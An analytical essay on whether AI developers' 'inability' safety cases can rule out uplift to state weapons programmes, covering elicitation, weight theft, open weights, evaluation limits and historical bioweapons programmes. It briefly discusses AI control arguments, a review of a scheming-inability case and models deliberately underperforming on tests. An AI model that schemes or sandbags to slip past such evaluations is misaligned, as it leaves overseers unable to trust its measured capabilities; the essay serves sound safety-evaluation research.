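# Whether AI inability claims can cover state weapons programmes

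## What an inability claim is, and how a state differs from other users

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even with no safeguards in place. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on such claims when they test a new model on tasks related to weapons or hacking, find that it does poorly, and conclude that they can release it. Much of that testing concerns novices. The question here is whether anyone can ever support such a claim when the user is a state weapons programme, which is an effort run or backed by a government to develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. These programmes differ widely in skill and money, but even a modest one can employ scientists and work on a problem for years.

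### Inability, control and trustworthiness

A developer who wants regulators or the public to rely on an inability claim has to argue for it, usually by making a safety case, as the nuclear and aviation industries already do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context of use. Every safety case states an objective, argues that the developer has met it, gives evidence for that argument, and specifies the scope within which it holds. In an illustrative sketch, the paper sets the objective at a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

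*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe by comparing them to reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. He may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), he may be in jail (control), or he may be able to take it but not steal (trustworthiness). The infant is harmless wherever he is put. An inability argument must likewise show that the model would be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published it and removed every restriction.

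The exact wording of an inability claim matters more for states than for other users. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which works through a hacking example, describes the model as incapable "even absent any safeguards". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as incapable "regardless of how it is modified or used". On a narrow reading, the first wording covers only the removal of safeguards such as filters and refusals. The second also covers what a user adds, such as new training data, tools and surrounding software, and a state can add a great deal. But nobody can mean "regardless" literally, since a government with enough data and computing power could retrain almost any model into something very different, and the danger would then come more from the government's contribution than from the model.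 The sketch by Buhl and colleagues handles this with a buffer that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus further training with over 10% of the original training compute. It calls for a new safety case once users have exceeded those allowances. That seems reasonable for a product the developer can watch, but an outsider has no obvious way to tell when a weapons programme has exceeded them.

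A control argument relies on barriers such as monitoring or isolation to stop a model that is capable of harm. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition of any control argument. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. A trustworthiness argument also applies to a model that is capable of harm, but it relies on how training has shaped the model's behaviour, including its refusal of dangerous requests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* groups refusal training with inability because both are intrinsic to the model. This grouping is misleading for states. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, list undoing safety training among the things malicious actors can do to a model whose weights they have. Inability is therefore the only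 one of these arguments that does not depend on who holds the weights, which makes it attractive where states are concerned.

An inability argument is probably also the first kind of safety argument to stop working as AI improves. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as potentially strong evidence for today's systems but expect them to become less useful for more capable ones, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work (by economic value) would likely have some of the dangerous capabilities too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the worry to control arguments, which also need capabilities to stay below some threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* adds that anyone who cites capability tests as proof of safety is already making an inability argument, and that confidence in it should fall as the results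 approach the danger threshold.

### Elicitation, uplift and baseline

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools such as a web browser, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and expert guidance. Testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model. How much is enough depends on which users they are worried about. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for unsophisticated users and ask for more thorough elicitation as the user's skill rises. By that standard, an inability claim that covers a leading state needs elicitation as good as the best that state could do, including with methods it keeps secret.

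Uplift is how much better an actor does with a model than without it, which is the baseline. Bengio and colleagues describe how an uplift study might compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. For a weapons programme, the baseline is what it can do with its own staff, equipment and files, plus any other model it already runs. A model that helps a biology student through a procedure may offer nothing to a scientist who has done the work for twenty years, or it may help her more than the student, because she knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly help people with expertise or novices.

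An inability claim about a state depends on the difference between the best its weapons programme could do with the model and the best it could do without it. Outsiders usually don't know either of these.

### What a state can bring

A lone user has a computer, an internet connection and whatever he already knows. A state can give a model to a team of experts who catch its mistakes and fill in the steps it leaves out, and can test the results in its own laboratories. It can buy computing power, and its intelligence services can steal things it cannot buy. It may also have secret data. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a private database of software vulnerabilities, which would be better for fine-tuning than anything the testers have. A state can also keep working for years after a developer's test period has ended.

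The last of these is the easiest to quantify. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the US research organisation RAND (2024), has a scale that grades attempts to break into an AI company by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scale and its five classes of "operational capacity" (OC).

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who runs such operations |
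|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; insiders also belong here |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
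| OC5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The budget grows a millionfold from the top row to the bottom. The classes describe operations, not countries, so one government can appear in several rows. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are OC5.

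The scale measures skill at theft, though, which is a poor guide to skill at making weapons, since a country with excellent hackers may have mediocre virologists. A country can also be poor by most standards and still be very good at stealing. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or roughly $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations.

It helps to distinguish top-tier states from moderately resourced ones, because a test result that reassures about one may not reassure about the other. A top-tier state has mature weapons laboratories, classified archives and plenty of computing power. A moderately resourced state has a real budget and some trained people, with gaps it would like to fill. Each is an easier case for an inability claim in one respect and a harder case in another. The top-tier state can get the most out of a model but starts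 from a high baseline, so the model may have little to add. The moderately resourced state is likely to be worse at elicitation but has more room for uplift.

### How a state reaches a model

The simplest way for a state to get access to a model is to become a customer, openly or through a front company. The model then stays on the developer's machines, and all the deployment controls stay in force: user checks, filters, monitoring, account bans and limited release. The developer can also correct the model or withdraw it. But the provider may not recognise who the customer is. Providers block accounts associated with known malicious actors, as Bengio and colleagues describe, but a good front company would not be known as one. Filters and refusals still apply to a customer the provider has failed to identify, but bans and user-specific restrictions do not.

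Theft of the weights removes nearly all of this. According to RAND, a thief needs only two other things to use a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring. These are the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run it, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). User checks, external filters and account bans stay on the developer's servers. The stolen weights keep only what training put into them, and the new owner can train away refusals. Gaps in the model's knowledge may last longer. Bengio and colleagues report that leaving harmful material out of the training data can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. A state that has the missing material could still try to add it back.

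It is hard to say how often this happens. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND had already counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. But many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is therefore weak evidence about whether top-tier states in particular have stolen weights.

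A state can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. This takes no spies and carries no risk of exposure. The state can run the model offline, where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall the copy or force a correction onto it. As with theft, only what is in the weights carries over. Open models trail the best closed ones, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A programme that plans in years can wait that long. Open models also raise every state's baseline, so a newer closed model may add little to what the state already has, even if the total help available to it keeps growing.

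A control argument can cover a state that uses the model as a customer, but once the state has the weights, the safety case has to rely mostly on the model being unable to help with a weapons programme.

### A false claim and an unsupported one

Whether a given model helps state weapons programmes is often confused with whether anyone outside a state could show that it does not. A model might add nothing to some country's work on nerve agents, so that the inability claim is true, while no outsider has good enough evidence to establish it. The claim would then fail in a safety case, because the developer carries the burden of proof, but that failure would not be evidence that the model is dangerous.

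Inability claims are hard to establish partly because they require proving a negative. A tester can show that a model has a capability just by getting it to perform the task. Clymer and colleagues require a developer who claims the capability is absent to argue, among other things, that its red team (the people who play the attacker) is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. The developer therefore has to work out who the real attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be.

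Secrecy complicates each of these when the user is a state. In safety engineering, a defeater is a stated reason why a claim may be false even though the evidence offered for it is true. Goemans and colleagues include among their defeaters that attack methods may be secret for national security reasons and that nation states may have better data than the evaluators. Bengio and colleagues note that data on how state actors use AI in biological and chemical work is often classified. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national authorities and setting thresholds conservatively, so that the model would still not be dangerous after some unseen improvement. A friendly government's weapons scientists know far more than a company does about what a programme needs, though they too would be guessing at a rival's baseline. A wide enough margin can make up for much of what evaluators don't know.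 Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine what a state could have done to change that. An inability claim that covers states is therefore not hopeless in principle, but it gets harder to support as the margin shrinks.

An example from outside the weapons field shows that an inability claim can be poorly supported even if nobody has proved it false. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need for scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case. Without showing that the model could scheme, the reviewers objected that one set of tests was narrow, that others provided less independent evidence than one would expect from their number,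 and that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance. They also argued that behavioural tests alone are not enough for a high-stakes decision when nobody can inspect the system's workings. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind case around control measures, and finds that many objections that would defeat an inability argument on its own then matter less. A developer can rely on such measures against a state only while the weights stay with the developer.

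In weapons testing, developers have already stopped short of claiming inability for users much less capable than a state. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 although its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, and OpenAI described its safeguards for ChatGPT Agent as precautionary. A developer can at least recruit novices, pay them and watch them work, which it cannot do with a foreign weapons programme.

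## What would have to be shown about a state

An inability claim links a general statement about risk to a test score through a series of steps, and it covers a state only if every step holds for a state. Goemans and colleagues set out those steps in their 2024 template. They wrote it about hacking and present it as a proof of concept, but AISI, which worked on it with them, expects the approach to work in other areas.

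### From a statement about risk to a test score

The template begins with the objective that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues keep this qualitative because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical probability of harm. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

They then separate conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. Experts understand conventional attacks well enough to test for them, but nobody can test in advance for an attack unlike any seen before. The developer therefore promises to watch for novel attacks after release and to take the system offline if they appear. This promise offers little protection against a state that holds the weights, because the state can run the system itself.

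For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. The running example is a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Since testers can't attack a real power grid, they use proxy tasks, in this case "capture the flag" exercises, where the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string from a practice system. The developer has to show that these tasks predict success in a real attack and that their danger thresholds are set correctly, ideally by having people of known skill attempt the same tasks.

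Testers then evaluate the model. They can run it automatically, have a human give it hints, or give it to people and measure how much better they do. They might find, for example, that the model scored no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Finally, the developer has to show that elicitation was adequate, meaning that the low score reflects the model's limits and not a weak attempt to draw out its abilities.

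For states, the first problem is the template's definition of uplift. Goemans and colleagues rank seven kinds of threat actor, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state, and they count uplift only when the model raises an actor to a higher tier. A well-resourced state is already in the top tier, so no model could uplift it by this definition, and the inability claim would be true of any system. A model could uplift a moderately resourced state, but the measure is very coarse. The model would have to turn operations that cost up to $10 million and last several months into the equivalent of operations that cost up to $1 billion and last years. Doubling the number of attacks the state could run would not count alone. Goemans and colleagues recognise part of this problem and call for a broader notion of uplift that includes larger and more frequent attacks. For a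 weapons programme, a usable definition would probably have to refer to time, cost or the chance of success.

The developer also has to specify which state it means. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing a threat actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Developers would fix the profile before testing, as medical researchers register a trial before running it. That would stop a developer from testing against a hobbyist and reporting the result as if it applied to threat actors in general. But while an outsider can fill in most of a hobbyist's profile from common knowledge, governments work hard to hide several of these attributes of their weapons programmes.

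### From novices to states

No developer can test every combination of actor, harm and target, so Goemans and colleagues advise evaluating at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if the system cannot enable even these, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern.

Some recent evaluations test only this end of the range. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the relevant field, no laboratory, and access to the model only through a commercial service. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which 527 red teams planned attacks on paper. The study recruited only people with minimal scientific training and excluded,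 for instance, anyone with a degree in the field.

Inferring that a model can't help a state because it can't help novices is sound if the model knows next to nothing. If it can't explain a basic exploit to a beginner, it won't find a subtle one for a professional. But helping a novice is easier only in that the material is simpler. The model also has to do nearly the whole job, because a novice can't repair an answer that is mostly right. If a model gets seven steps of a ten-step job right, a novice who doesn't know which three are wrong will fail, but a team of specialists can spot the mistakes, do those three steps itself and save time on the rest. A test with novices would correctly record no uplift, but the developer wouldn't learn from it whether the model helps the specialists.

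In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) describes a language model that did much better with a knowledgeable user. He tested it on a biological threat that he and other scientists had analysed in unpublished work. Ten people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the analysis, spent an hour on the problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 28.5 out of 100 on average. Two others who had only web search averaged 43.5. Esvelt then prompted the same model himself, trying not to give anything away, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 when he prompted it in the same way.

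Esvelt suggests that models pass through four stages. At first a model cannot reason about a given threat for any user. Later it can do so for an expert who already knows of the threat, then for an expert who doesn't (his example is a bioweapons researcher), and finally for an unskilled user. If models move through the stages in this order, a model becomes useful to a state's scientists before it becomes useful to novices, and a developer who tests models only with novices will miss that earlier change. Esvelt allows that a model might skip a stage.

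The experiment covered one threat and thirteen people, including Esvelt, who says he cannot rule out that his prompts gave hints. He also already knew the answer, so he learned nothing new from the model. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that informed users get more out of a model, but not that they gain more over what they could do without it. For states, the most informative case would be scientists who know only part of the answer, and the experiment included none.

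Gupta and colleagues left out skilled people, arguing that such people could already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with the model's contribution. But a control group of equally skilled people without the model would separate the two, just as their own control group does for non-experts. They also argue that most safety frameworks assess whether a model enables people who posed no credible threat before. That is a fair reason for their design, but it means their results have little bearing on states.

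The inference also depends on the premise that the model cannot help novices. As the previous section described, several companies could no longer rule out in 2025 that their models could do so. The evidence is mixed. Among the studies that Gupta and colleagues list, Arora and colleagues found that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues, who put 153 novices in a real laboratory, found no significant uplift on their main measure. The Amazon study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. But a developer who can say only that a model might help novices cannot rely on that premise, and has to argue about states directly.

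AISI advises that confidence should fall as results approach a threshold. Small errors can then change the verdict, whether because the tests miss some of the model's capability, the threshold is in the wrong place or the model deliberately underperforms. AISI expects developers of more capable systems to need other arguments, such as that safeguards prevent misuse, but that argument is little help once a state has the weights.

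### What a state may have that testers lack

Under the template, testers should match the elicitation that the threat actor could achieve. Similarly, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers obliges signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. Some developers have also adopted the idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework at 75% on this point and suggests that the company give more detail about the resources it assumes threat actors have. This is the right standard, but nobody outside a state knows what elicitation that state could achieve.

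Each of the template's defeaters about states undermines a different part of the argument. Secret attack methods may be missing from the developer's list of risk models, and private data may make fine-tuning work better for a state than it did for the testers. Elicitation may also have advanced in secret. Testers follow progress in elicitation through public leaderboards and technical forums, but someone who finds a better technique may have good reasons not to publish it.

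Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate how likely these defeaters are to hold. They had 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play experts such as economists and futurists, and combined their forecasts. The combined estimates were 69% for the defeater about undisclosed attacks, 62% for the one about undisclosed elicitation advances, and 73% for the one about private data. These figures deserve very little weight, because the simulated experts have no secret information and 50 copies of one model can easily make the same mistake.

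Under the assurance method that Barrett and colleagues apply, if investigators can neither confirm nor dismiss a defeater (a reason to doubt a claim), the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, including the top-level claim. Secrecy about states tends to produce doubts of this kind. Barrett and colleagues also worked through a fragment of the cyber template with seven independent components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If one component were a claim about a state's private data that deserved only 80% confidence, confidence in the fragment could not exceed 80%. They point out that a case with several separate arguments for the same claim might do better, and they expect developers to be able to mitigate or remove most of the template's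 defeaters with more work.

One of the template's replies is that developers should work with national authorities, which has become more practical since 2024. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes agreements with AI companies that support testing by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in classified environments. Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across government may take part. These evaluators may know of attacks that no company has heard of, and in principle they could also fine-tune the models on secret data.

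But if a government found that a model helped with a secret method, it might be unable to explain the finding without revealing the method. A government is also poorly placed to support a claim about states in general, because it is itself a state and may have a cyber programme that the model helps. And reviewers of a safety case need evidence they can examine, but if an all-clear is classified, they must take the agency's word for it. They may have to do so more often. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* claims that the US National Cyber Director has told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models.

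Developers can try to account for a state's secret elicitation techniques and private data by setting conservative thresholds. This works if the testers know roughly how much more a state could get out of the model than they did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) mentions a case in which new tooling raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one set of hacking tasks from 5% to 71%. A developer who saw the 5% and had set the threshold at 20% would have thought the fourfold margin generous. Thresholds low enough to allow for such jumps would also flag many harmless models, and developers have commercial reasons to resist them. A low threshold also doesn't help with an attack method that nobody thought to test, because there is no score to compare with it. Conservative thresholds are therefore an otherwise good safeguard that becomes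 weak when a model is close to dangerous.

### Floors and ceilings

Barnett and Thiergart object more generally that a failed test shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not get the model to succeed. Tests therefore establish lower bounds on what a model can do, while a safety claim needs an upper bound. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best possible elicitation method, and a model that narrowly fails every part of a task might get what it lacks from material a user puts in the prompt. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

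For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that the developer doesn't need to know everything the model could do under ideal conditions, because a person can misuse only those capabilities that people manage to elicit. If evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of a model, and they still fail, then attackers should fail too. Unlike most customers, evaluators can work with a version that has had no safety training and can fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. These advantages are enough against amateurs, but they disappear if an attacker steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

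A state might also have more money and more specialised expertise than the evaluators. To show that the evaluators are still better, someone would have to know how good the state is. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this information is classified and that public sources support only limited inferences.

Although testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, failed attempts are still evidence of inability. This evidence gets stronger as testers try harder and in more varied ways, particularly when the model does not come close. Engineers in other fields routinely rely on such evidence. It is harder to show that testers have outperformed a state, because more testing does not reveal what the state can do. This problem might shrink if future models need less special tooling to carry out long tasks, which Barnett and Thiergart suggest as a very uncertain prediction. Evaluators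 and states would then get more similar results from the same model, apart from whatever a state gained from its secret data. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a proof of sufficient elicitation among the things inspectors might want, and warns that such a proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has come close to conceding the point. Zhang quotes its February 2026 statement about Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next threshold, which concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes, "may soon be difficult or impossible".

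### States already have experts

The best argument for extending an inability claim to states is that a state with a weapons programme already employs experts, and a model that knows less than they do has little to teach them. Even perfect elicitation cannot bring out knowledge the model lacks, so the argument does not require anyone to outperform the state at elicitation. A developer can gather much of the evidence by comparing the model with experts it hires. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument. They think sophisticated attackers are a less pressing concern while AI systems do not significantly exceed human abilities, since such attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on elicitation.

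This argument is convincing for a top-tier state and a model well below expert level. It gets weaker as models improve, and it can fail before a model beats experts at everything, because a model with worse judgement than a specialist can still know more about neighbouring fields. Zhang describes an August 2025 OpenAI assessment in which the best models scored within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risk. A developer can no longer assume that its model is well below expert level, although answering questions is not the same as laboratory work.

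A state may also have experts but too few of them. Specialists in one discipline can be close to novices in the next, and a moderately resourced programme may have three people who understand a process and work for ten. A merely competent model could then be valuable by doing work the programme has nobody to do, even if it teaches those three people nothing. Secrecy probably makes such shortages worse. A clandestine programme cannot advertise for staff or ask foreign colleagues for advice, but it can put questions to a model on its own computers without telling anyone outside. Historical evidence would be needed to establish how often real programmes were short of people rather than materials or money.

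Automation is another exception. Barnett and Thiergart note that a system below human level could still matter if it made unprecedented attacks possible through automation. In cyber operations, a thousand mediocre searches may find vulnerabilities that a few excellent analysts never have time to look for. Comparing the model with an expert doesn't show whether the model would help a state that lacks hours of work. Automation probably matters less for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where more of the work is physical.

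A state will also try harder to elicit a model's capabilities when the model offers it more. Barnett and Thiergart expect malicious actors to invest heavily in elicitation once a system offers them new capabilities or large enough savings. So a developer can't assume that elicitation effort will stay fixed as models improve. The gap between testers' results and a state's may be small for a weak model that no state tries to use, then widen once a model is useful enough to justify the effort.

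### A worked example

An invented example shows how these unknowns affect a verdict. Suppose a weapons programme takes 60 months without a model, and a model can speed up stages that take 24 of those months. The developer counts the model as safe if it shortens the whole programme by less than 20%. Testers find that it shortens those stages by 30%. That saves 7.2 months, or 12% of the total, so the inability claim appears to hold.

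If the state is better at elicitation than the testers and gets a 60% cut, it saves 14.4 months, or 24%, and the claim is false. The claim is also false if the testers were right about the 30% cut but wrong about the programme, and the stages the model can speed up take 45 months. The saving is then 13.5 months, or 22.5%.

| Stages the model can speed up | Saving with a 30% cut | Saving with a 60% cut | Cut needed to reach the 20% threshold |
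|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 60 months | 12% | 24% | 50% |
| 45 of 60 months | 22.5% | 45% | About 27% |

The overall time saving is the share of the programme's time spent on work the model can speed up, multiplied by the fraction the model cuts from that time. The evaluator knows neither number. More testing would give a better estimate of the cut the evaluator's own team can achieve, but it would not show what the state's team can achieve or how the programme divides its time.

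By the same formula, a developer could support the claim without matching the state's elicitation. If the model could speed up only stages that together take less than 12 of the 60 months, even cutting them to nothing would save less than 20%, and the claim would hold however good the state was at elicitation. The developer would need evidence that most of the programme's time goes on work the model can't shorten, such as building facilities or waiting for materials. That evidence would have to come from people who know about weapons programmes, since no test of the model could supply it.

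The calculation assumes that the stages follow one another, but in real programmes they may overlap. Speeding up one stage may save no time if a slower stage runs alongside it. The calculation also doesn't work for a programme that would never have succeeded without the model, because there is no original duration from which to take a percentage.

The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Suppose the state already runs an open-weight model that cuts the 24 months of work by 20%, so the programme takes 55.2 months. A new model that cuts the same work by 30% would shorten the programme to 52.8 months. Compared with the open-weight model, the new one saves only about 4% and passes easily, although the programme is now 12% shorter than the 60 months it would have taken without any model. A series of models could each pass while the total saving rose above 20%. To detect this, a developer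 would have to measure every new model against the same fixed baseline, such as what the programme could do before it had any language model.

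## What past state weapons programmes had and lacked

Outsiders can rarely see what a current weapons programme can do or where it loses time, but some past programmes have left records and witnesses. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, spent over a decade researching biological weapons programmes and interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American ones. She concludes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) that developing these weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that results rarely live up to the investment. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), who reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, accept most of her argument but dispute parts of it, including how she judges success.

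### Four states and a cult

The book compares four state programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum also tried to make biological weapons, with plenty of resources but no state support.

| Programme | What it had | What held it back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost three decades of work; complete research, production and testing facilities | Divided management, repeated reorganisation, low priority | No weapon that suited the military |
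| Soviet Union | Very large funds, a long history of relevant science | Central planning, shortages, secrecy, political interference | Large stocks of agents, but less than its leaders wanted |
| Iraq | A reasonably strong scientific base at the start | Secrecy, fear, party loyalists in scientists' jobs | Failure, in the book's view |
| South Africa | State backing, but far less time and money than the superpowers | Secrecy, corruption, lack of expertise | Assassination weapons, nothing larger |
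| Aum Shinrikyo | Money and determination | No state support, lack of expertise, a disruptive move | No working biological weapon |

The comparison mostly ranks the programmes rather than giving figures. For example, Alex Spelling, a historian and one of the reviewers, says that the Soviet Union spent "a comparative fortune" in the 1970s and 1980s, but he doesn't give a sum. Money and scientists don't explain the whole pattern, because the United States had both and never got a weapon its armed forces could use.

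Iraq and the Soviet Union are the most useful pair to compare, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they managed their programmes in much the same way. Soviet officials punished failure, so staff focused on following procedures and sometimes faked results. The programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a press report about a Soviet defector that Lynn Eden cites in her introduction to the reviews. According to the book, this was because the country's long record in the relevant sciences gave it a head start. Iraq had some good scientists too, but the regime soon replaced them with members of the ruling Ba'ath party.

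The political scientist Jacques Hymans finds this explanation incomplete. He asks how a Soviet programme as badly run as the book claims could have used the country's scientific strength at all. He suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may have helped, because its scientists could escape Moscow's attention, while those in the small Iraqi programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. If he is right, the number of scientists in a country would be a poor guide to its baseline. An evaluator would also need to know how much freedom the scientists had to do their jobs, which is harder to find out.

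Hymans also objects that the book never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and he thinks it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the book dates large-scale tests of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. He infers that a weapon for mass killing may be easier to make than a battlefield weapon, which has to be predictable and spare the attacker's own troops. South Africa's programme also looks different when judged by its main task, which was to supply assassination weapons. Death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively.

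Much of the record of failure concerns military usefulness. A programme that aims only to cause mass casualties may be more capable without AI help than the book's verdicts suggest. The model would then have less to add, but the programme might also need less help to succeed. A developer therefore has to specify the outcome it is worried about before citing past failures to support an inability claim.

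### Skill that people learn by practice

Much of the book concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't get from a text. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley follows the sociologist Harry Collins in distinguishing two kinds. The first is unspoken knowledge that a scientist could explain, but usually nobody notices that it needs explaining until two people work side by side. The second is inexpressible because it is unconscious or too complicated to put into words, and people pass it on only by working together for a long time.

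Written protocols leave out much of what researchers learn in the laboratory. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, retells its example of a controversial influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The published article was eight pages long and could not convey what a large team of scientists and technicians had learned in that time. Researchers also change standard protocols to suit their own laboratories and rarely record the changes.

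Tacit knowledge is also easy to lose. Both superpowers had long delays and repeated failures when they moved weapons work between sites or teams, and Aum had similar trouble after it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Spelling describes how the United States tried in the early 2000s to reproduce a foam material for Trident missile warheads that it had made before. Many of the specialists had retired, and the work ran into problems and rising costs. A top-tier state's baseline can therefore fall, and an evaluator can't assume that a country keeps every capability it once had.

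Expertise doesn't transfer easily between fields either, so a virologist can't simply take over a biochemist's work. But the book's cases don't show how often a shortage of particular specialists delayed a programme.

### Secrecy and fear

Most weapons programmes have to operate in secret, which makes tacit knowledge harder to share. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), an earlier article with the same title as the book, argues that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme and that small programmes face the same constraints as large ones. The problem grew after the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons and drove the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes underground. The Soviet programme expanded greatly in those years, but secrecy raised its costs and harmed its science.

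Secrecy also affects whom a programme hires and how it organises them. According to Egert, the book finds that covert programmes choose people for loyalty over scientific skill, arrange the work to avoid detection, and let fear influence decisions about research. Eden cites similar trouble in Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's history of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes, in which frightened scientists and officials gave their dictators unrealistic accounts of how long the work would take and how well it was going.

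### What a model's advice could and could not fill

The nearest historical parallel to advice from a model is probably technical help from abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts such help as one of the factors in a programme's outcome, but its value depends on the recipient's "absorptive capacity", meaning the recipient's ability to understand the help and use it. Unlike a foreign adviser, a model leaves no travel records and is available at any hour, but it can't stand next to a technician and see what they are doing wrong.

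A model is most obviously useful for explicit knowledge, which people can write down. It can find documents, explain them, and help adapt a general method to local conditions. It may also supply some tacit knowledge that one laboratory never wrote down, because another may have mentioned it in a thesis or an online discussion. OpenAI's 2025 results on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting suggest that models have learned some of this. But a written test can measure only what people can put into words, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about skills that they can't describe.

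Models could also ease the shortage of specialists. A virologist could use one to learn enough biochemistry to avoid basic mistakes, and a compartmentalised team could ask it questions that the team is not allowed to ask colleagues. A state could retrain a model on its own laboratory records to lose less knowledge when people retire. It is uncertain whether programmes could do this well, because records leave out so much and a secretive government might not let anyone collect them in one place.

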